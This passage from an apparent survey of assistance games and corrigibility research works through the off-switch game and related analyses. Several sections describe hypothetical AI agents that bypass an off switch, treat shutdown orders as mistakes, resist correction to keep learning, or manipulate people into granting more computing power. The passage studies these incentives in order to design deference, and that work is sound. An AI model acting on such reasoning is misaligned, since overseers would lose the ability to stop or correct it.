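These figures follow the order that Milli and Dragan proved. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that it is still worthwhile for the robot to expect teaching, because this makes it more responsive and lets the human reach either goal. But a human who wants the tall shape and isn't teaching gets the wrong shape half the time. The signal also weakens if the human is less rational. If the second-level robot has β = 1, a block at the side raises the probability that the final robot assigns to the wide shape from 20% to about 31% when the human's β is 1, and to 71% when the human's β is 5.

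They prove that these four levels give an optimal solution to the whole game if every goal has its own signal and signalling loses no reward compared with playing alongside a robot that already knows the goal. Their algorithm checks these conditions and finds the signals in time proportional to |Θ| × |A_H| × |A_R|, once the values of the game with a known goal are available. The paperclips game does not meet these conditions, since three human actions cannot identify every value of θ and some signals slightly reduce the human's reward.

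### What the players must already share

These solutions assume that the human and the robot start from the same prior, so that the human can predict what the robot will believe. The two may also need to agree on a code. In the cooking game, waiting means "sandwich", so a human who pauses to answer the phone may get a sandwich by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their reduction treats the two players as if someone could program both, which is impossible with a real person.

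Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study players who learn to coordinate over many rounds without a shared prior. The human's preference can change between rounds, but not in response to what the players do. Their algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best total reward possible with fixed policies. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most researchers doubt. However, the human has to follow a particular learning algorithm, and the assistant sees the reward after every round, whereas a direct learning agent never sees it.

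The robot also needs a model of how the human chooses actions. If that model is a fixed policy that depends only on θ and what has happened so far, the policy serves as the likelihood and the game becomes ordinary direct Bayesian learning. In REVOIR, the clarification method described earlier, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a language model as the model of the human, and test the assistant with a different simulated user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) supports this caution, warning that an assistant trained with a role-playing language model may see too narrow a range of conversations and then fail with real people.

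The Minecraft researchers could learn their human models from data because they gave each player a blueprint, so each player's actions were labelled with a known goal. Outside an experiment, a principal's goal is rarely known in this way.

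## Deference and shutdown under reward uncertainty

An agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason. Their model is a small assistance game in which the human can only press a switch or leave it alone. This game and its successors concern the incentives of an ideal maximiser, not the behaviour of particular trained systems.

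### The off-switch game

The agent is considering one action, which is worth U to the principal. The principal knows U, while the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent moves first and has three options:

- Act at once, bypassing the switch. This is worth U.
- Switch itself off. This is worth 0.
- Announce the action and wait. The principal then either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches the agent off, for 0.

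A principal who never makes mistakes allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Taking averages gives

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is better. Waiting is therefore never worse than either, and it is strictly better than both if the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative.

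In the running example, where the agent is 60% sure of diamonds, delivering one has U = +1 with probability 0.6 and U = −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.2, as before, while waiting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The difference of 0.4 is the expected loss that the principal's veto prevents.

The veto is useful because it depends on U. If lightning were equally likely to disable the agent whatever the value of U, exposure to lightning could only reduce the 0.2 the agent expects from acting. The agent would therefore protect itself from lightning but not from the principal. It values the principal's decision as it would value the answer to a question, because the decision carries information about U.

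The main result also assumes that waiting doesn't reduce the reward. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues) credits Freedman and Gleave with showing that this assumption is necessary. If waiting reduces the reward by 0.1 and the agent assigns probability p to diamonds, waiting is worth p − 0.1 and acting is worth 2p − 1. The agent then stops waiting once p is above 0.9, even if the principal never makes mistakes.

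### Mistakes at the switch

Now suppose the principal makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever object they want. In the example, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e.

Waiting is better than acting as long as e, the principal's probability of making a mistake, is below 0.4, the agent's own probability of being wrong. At any confidence above one half, the agent waits if the principal is less likely to make a mistake than the agent is, and otherwise acts. At 95% confidence, it waits only for a principal who is wrong less than 5% of the time.

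Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of when to stop it, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

They also derive a general formula for a normally distributed belief about U, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

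σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(override).

The slope measures how quickly the principal's probability of allowing the action rises with U. An override is a decision that goes against the agent's best guess. The first term is the benefit of having a principal who responds to U, and the second is the loss the overrides would cause if they were unrelated to U.

For example, let μ = 1 and compare a principal who never makes mistakes with one who misjudges U by a random error with standard deviation 1:

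| Agent's uncertainty (σ) | Advantage of waiting, perfect principal | Advantage of waiting, error-prone principal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.13 |

The uncertain agent waits whether its principal is perfect or error-prone. The more confident agent has almost no reason to wait for a perfect principal and prefers to bypass an error-prone one.

A designer might try to make an agent more deferential by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this strengthened the agent's incentive to wait, but the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from, because an agent that is too uncertain is bad at choosing which one to propose.

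*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restated the problem as a standard game of incomplete information, in which chance draws U at the start. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that this version leaves out learning and treats an irrational human as someone who minimises their own utility. In their version, the human first sends the agent a set of preferences between options, and the agent infers a utility function from them. They prove that only an agent that represents its uncertainty has a reason to defer to a human with limited judgement.

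In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences, an agent that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Three agents that approximated the full posterior in different ways all deferred in some cases and made similar decisions. Even a rough posterior was therefore enough to create an incentive to defer.

### When each side knows something the other does not

The basic game assumes that the principal knows everything relevant to U. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and find that an agent can have a good reason to bypass even a perfectly rational principal.

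In their example, an assistant writes code to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
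| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a human with version 1.0 expects an average of −1 from running the code and stops it. A human with version 2.0 expects +2 and allows it. The overall value is 1.

The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code. Legacy code is worth 1 on average, and modern code now runs only on version 2.0. The overall value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 1.75. The assistant bypasses the switch half the time, although both players want the same thing and the human makes no mistakes.

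If the assistant could tell the human which type of code it had written, the human could stop exactly the two harmful combinations, which would give a value of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it has observed, or if the human already knows everything useful that the agent knows.

Partial improvements in information or communication can instead reduce deference. In a second version of the example, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If the human sees only the first digit, the best assistant always waits. If the human sees the full number, the best assistant runs one type of code without waiting, and the value rises from 1 to 4/3. The extra information lets the pair coordinate in a new way, which here involves less waiting. Letting the assistant send a few more messages can also make it defer less often.

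If the payoffs are right, these strategies benefit the principal by definition. Garber and colleagues worry that a payoff function may not capture everything the principal cares about. An agent that bypasses the off switch to maximise an incomplete payoff may do harm the principal would have prevented.

### When disobedience helps the principal

In the off-switch game, the agent makes one decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that receives a long series of orders, learns about θ* from them, and chooses each time whether to obey.

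An agent that acts on the posterior mean of θ provably never does worse, on average, than one that always obeys. The two do equally well only if the human always gives the best possible order. The proof assumes that the agent has the right model and that its actions don't affect later situations.

Suppose each of a principal's orders names the right object with probability 0.9, and the agent starts with even odds between diamonds and rocks. The first nine orders are for diamonds and the tenth is for a rock. The odds still favour diamonds by 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to 1, so the agent moves a diamond. If the principal does want diamonds, always obeying earns an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per order, while always moving diamonds earns 1.

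An agent that learns this way eventually obeys only the orders that are best for the principal. When the principal makes more mistakes, the agent has more to gain from disobeying but takes longer to learn what the principal wants.

The same reasoning can lead the agent to dismiss a correction that the principal intends. Suppose the first nine orders came from a form on which "diamonds" was already ticked, and the tenth, for a rock, is the first one the principal wrote by hand. An agent that doesn't know about the form treats the tenth order as a mistake. The principal would have to order a rock nine more times before the agent moved a rock.

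Milli and colleagues tested this kind of error by giving a simulated agent the wrong list of features that the human might care about. When the list included irrelevant features, the agent was too obedient but still ended up outperforming an agent that always obeyed. It was not obedient enough when the list was missing features, and could then do worse than the agent that always obeyed. They therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

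These simulations used the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of θ that best explains the orders regardless of the prior. This estimate is less accurate than a posterior mean when the model is right, but an agent using it follows the first order it receives if that order is the best action under some θ. A strong prior can lead a Bayesian agent to ignore that order. A wrong assumption about how noisy the human is only rescales the maximum-likelihood estimate, so it does not affect that agent's actions, but it can change a Bayesian agent's actions by changing how quickly the data outweigh the prior.

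The first advantage provides a test for a misspecified model. The agent obeys its first ten orders. For each order taken alone, it finds the θ that best explains the order and checks whether it would have obeyed under that θ. With the right features, the answer should nearly always be yes. If too many of the answers are no, the agent concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying.

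For example, suppose the agent can add one diamond and one rock to the goal area, remove one of each, or do nothing, and it thinks the principal cares only about the numbers of diamonds and rocks. Adding them is best if a diamond and a rock together are worth more than 0, and removing them is best if they are worth less. Doing nothing is never strictly best, so a principal who orders it probably cares about something else, such as keeping the room quiet.

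In the simulations, this test improved the results when features were missing and did not worsen them when no features were missing. The test can still miss an error that affects how the agent perceives the orders, as the next group of examples shows.

### A sign error in the reward formula

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an agent that holds correct beliefs about θ* but has a programming error in the formula R(s; θ). The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows its value. The agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1.

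In 10% of cases, a sign error gives the agent the formula 2 + 52θ for the risky action. It then values that action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human says. The true θ is 1 in half of these cases, so in 5% of all cases the human gets −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average.

Nothing the human does can make up for this. At best, the human gets 2 in the half of cases where θ is 0, and 1 in the 45% where θ is 1 and the formula is right. The total is

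0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

Adding an off switch doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it. After the agent chooses the risky path, the human can order it to shut down before the harm occurs, which gives a reward of 0. The faulty agent still expects a reward of 2 or 54 from continuing. Since it assumes that the human occasionally gives a random order, it treats the shutdown order as a mistake.

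The off-switch theorem compares the options by the agent's own expectations. Those expectations match the principal's real interests only if the prior, the likelihood and the reward formula are right. The faulty agent is uncertain about θ but certain that continuing is good, because its formula gives a positive number for both values of θ. Waiting for a veto therefore has no value to it. Better information about θ would not help, because the formula would still compute the wrong reward from the right θ.

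If the designer instead hard-codes the agent to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the agent takes the risky path anyway. A working agent earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

This works only if the faulty agent can't avoid the place where the command takes effect. If another route lets it skip that place, it takes the other route. Carey considers two ways to remove this incentive by rewarding shutdown:

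- A large fixed reward makes the faulty agent accept shutdown, but it makes the working agent shut down too. The human then gets 0.
- A compensating reward of the kind Armstrong proposed, described earlier, makes the agent indifferent once it reaches the switch. It still takes the other route if doing so brings even a slight benefit, such as spare parts from a dismantled switch.

Carey also describes an error that Milli and colleagues' test would miss. Suppose a bug makes the agent perceive a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the agent always performs the bad one. The human keeps ordering the good action, and the agent's model appears to predict these orders perfectly. The agent passes the test, stops deferring and performs the bad action from then on, so it never shuts down if the good action is shutting down.

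Carey chose the figures of 10% and −50 for illustration, so the game shows that the guarantee can fail but not how often it would. People need an off switch most when other parts of the system have failed, so it shouldn't depend on those parts being correct. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the agent has no incentive to remove. Carey thinks a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning agent could probably include one.

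### Fully updated deference

The reason to defer also weakens as the agent learns. In the running example, suppose the principal makes a mistake at the switch 5% of the time but answers questions correctly 90% of the time. The agent starts out 60% sure that the principal wants diamonds, so it waits. After one answer of "diamonds" it is 93% sure, but it still waits because its 7% chance of being wrong is higher than the principal's 5%. After a second answer of "diamonds" it is 99.2% sure, and it delivers the diamond without waiting.

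This is what the principal would want if the model is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a related limitation in their original paper. Their agent can learn about U only from the principal's decision at the switch. An agent with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. It describes an AI that has three candidate utility functions and has been acting mainly on the first. When the AI sees its programmers approach the shutdown button, it concludes that the first is wrong. It then assigns probability one half to each of the other two and believes that people would pursue the right one if it shut down.

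Suppose an AI is unsure which of two equally likely utility functions is right. The best policy for each is worth 10 under that function and 0 under the other, so guessing is worth 5. A compromise is also worth 5, while people working without the AI would achieve 6. The AI prefers to shut down because people, though less capable, know which goal to pursue.

But the AI can instead avoid being shut down, keep observing people until it knows which utility function is right, and then achieve a utility of 10. This is better than 6, so the AI resists shutdown. It can foresee this while still uncertain, which gives it a reason to protect itself from the start.

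Trying to prevent this by giving the AI uncertainty that it thinks no observation can resolve would also remove its reason to defer. The AI accepts shutdown only if it believes that people's actions depend on the right utility function, and in that case it can learn about the function by watching them. If it can't learn more, it acts on the average of the remaining candidates, as it would on a fixed goal.

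The outcome then depends on where the AI's beliefs settle once it has all the evidence. Arbital argues that, for every prior anyone can currently write down, this endpoint is probably far from what people want. The AI would then resist shutdown just as an AI with the wrong goal from the start would. It would also resist attempts to edit its prior, because a different prior would lead to a different endpoint.

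Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and wants to get it right, but it doesn't care about anything else people want. Once it learns that the colour is red, it needs no further information from people.

The article also records an exchange between Stuart Russell, who leads the research centre that developed assistance games, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose organisation raised the objection. Russell replied that the AI in the example could exist only if its designers had given zero probability to everything except paperclips. He said that an AI with a broad prior would avoid such certainty and ask permission for anything it didn't know to be harmless. He added that if the AI's final utility function is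 slightly wrong but still gives people 99.9% of the possible benefit, they are probably far better off than they would be on their own.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI can stop deferring while it is still uncertain, as long as it expects that further evidence isn't worth gathering. People would never need to switch off an AI with a perfect rule for learning human values, but an AI with an imperfect rule would not let them correct the rule. According to Astral Codex Ten, the central disagreement is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

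Suppose the agent's model is correct, meaning that the prior gives the true reward function some probability and the likelihood is right. If the agent refuses to shut down, it does so because it expects refusing to be better by the principal's own standards. Either it is right and the principal benefits, or it is wrong about some fact, which should happen less often as agents become more capable. On this view, fully updated deference is not a separate problem from misspecification.

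This reply clarifies the objection but doesn't remove it. An off switch is appealing partly because designers wouldn't need a model that leads to the right answer with unlimited data. If they had such a model, they would need the switch much less. Without one, the agent's uncertainty protects them only while it lasts. That protection could still be valuable if the agent has a lot left to learn and researchers improve the model in the meantime.

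A completely deferential assistant, which asks permission before every minor action, is of little use. Most people would prefer one that asks only when it is unsure, as a direct learning agent does. They can rely on such an agent only to the extent that its uncertainty matches its actual chance of being wrong, including the chance that its model is wrong.

### Ranking shutdown above the task

Designers who doubt that the model will be right can require deference directly. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give three conditions under which an agent is safe to leave running:

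- Obedience: the agent shuts down whenever the human tells it to.
- Vigilance: the human gives that order whenever, on the information they have, continuing would be worse than shutting down.
- Caution: shutting down is worth at least 0 on average.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the human gets at least 0 on average. The human orders a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, and the agent obeys, so the agent continues only when that is at least as good as shutting down. The human's average is therefore at least the value of always shutting down, which is at least 0 by the third condition. That condition also rules out an agent that makes itself indispensable so that nobody dares to switch it off.

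The guarantee does not depend on the agent's beliefs about θ*, so it would still hold despite Carey's sign error. But the conditions describe behaviour, and a designer still needs a way to produce it. They also allow some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall result was good enough that a vigilant human would let it continue.

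Benavoli and colleagues propose ranking obedience above everything else the agent values. They first consider adding a bonus to every outcome in which the agent follows the current instruction about whether to shut down. The bonus has to depend on that instruction, because an agent that always valued being on would prevent shutdown, and one that always valued being off would cause it.

No fixed bonus for obedience is large enough for every situation. If ignoring a shutdown order gains 10 per task, a bonus of 25 is enough when two tasks remain but not when three do. An infinite bonus would make all obedient actions equally good, so the agent could no longer choose between them. Benavoli and colleagues instead use a lexicographic ranking, in which the agent compares its options by obedience first and considers the task only when they tie.

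Such a ranking is harder to apply to other rules. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so an agent that put avoiding that risk above everything else could never drive. Shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as pilots prepare for an autopilot switching off.

Another proposal is to let people tell the agent that they can't compare two options. Suppose a principal cares about both speed and quiet, and weighs them differently from day to day when forced to choose. An agent that assumes a single utility function will see these choices as inconsistent. If it interprets the inconsistency as a 20% error rate, it will stop deferring to the principal about whether to shut down once it is more than 80% sure of its own judgement. An agent that allows for incomparable options can learn a separate utility function for each concern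 and doesn't have to treat the reversals as mistakes.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, goes further and stops relying on reward uncertainty for deference. The agent has five objectives, in order of priority:

1. Wait for the human's decision.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that permanently remove options.
5. Do the task.

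The agent maximises a weighted sum of these objectives, with weights α₁ to α₅. The weights must be far enough apart that a lower objective can't outweigh a higher one. Choosing to wait instead of acting adds 2α₁ to the sum. If the task reward always lies between −B and B, the lower objectives can give acting an advantage of at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅, so α₁ must be more than half of that. Finite weights are enough because the task reward is bounded.

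Nayebi proves that, in a one-step game with private information on both sides, every optimal policy for this agent waits. This holds however the information is divided, so the agent avoids the surprising effects that Garber and colleagues found. In their file-deletion game without messages, it would always wait and earn 1, while the best strategy earns 1.75. Guaranteed deference therefore loses 0.75 in that game, although truthful messages could recover it.

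A deferential agent isn't necessarily beneficial, because a careless human may approve harmful actions. Nayebi's guarantee of a benefit therefore also assumes that the human is vigilant and that shutting down is harmless on average. If the agent must learn the five objectives from data, the probability of a violation is at most a constant times the combined error in learning and planning. That constant grows as the gaps between the weights shrink.

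The first objective depends only on whether the agent waited, which is much easier to specify than how a principal's behaviour depends on θ*. A sign error in the task reward would not affect this objective as long as that reward stayed within its bounds, but a sign error in the objective itself would still produce an agent that avoids waiting.
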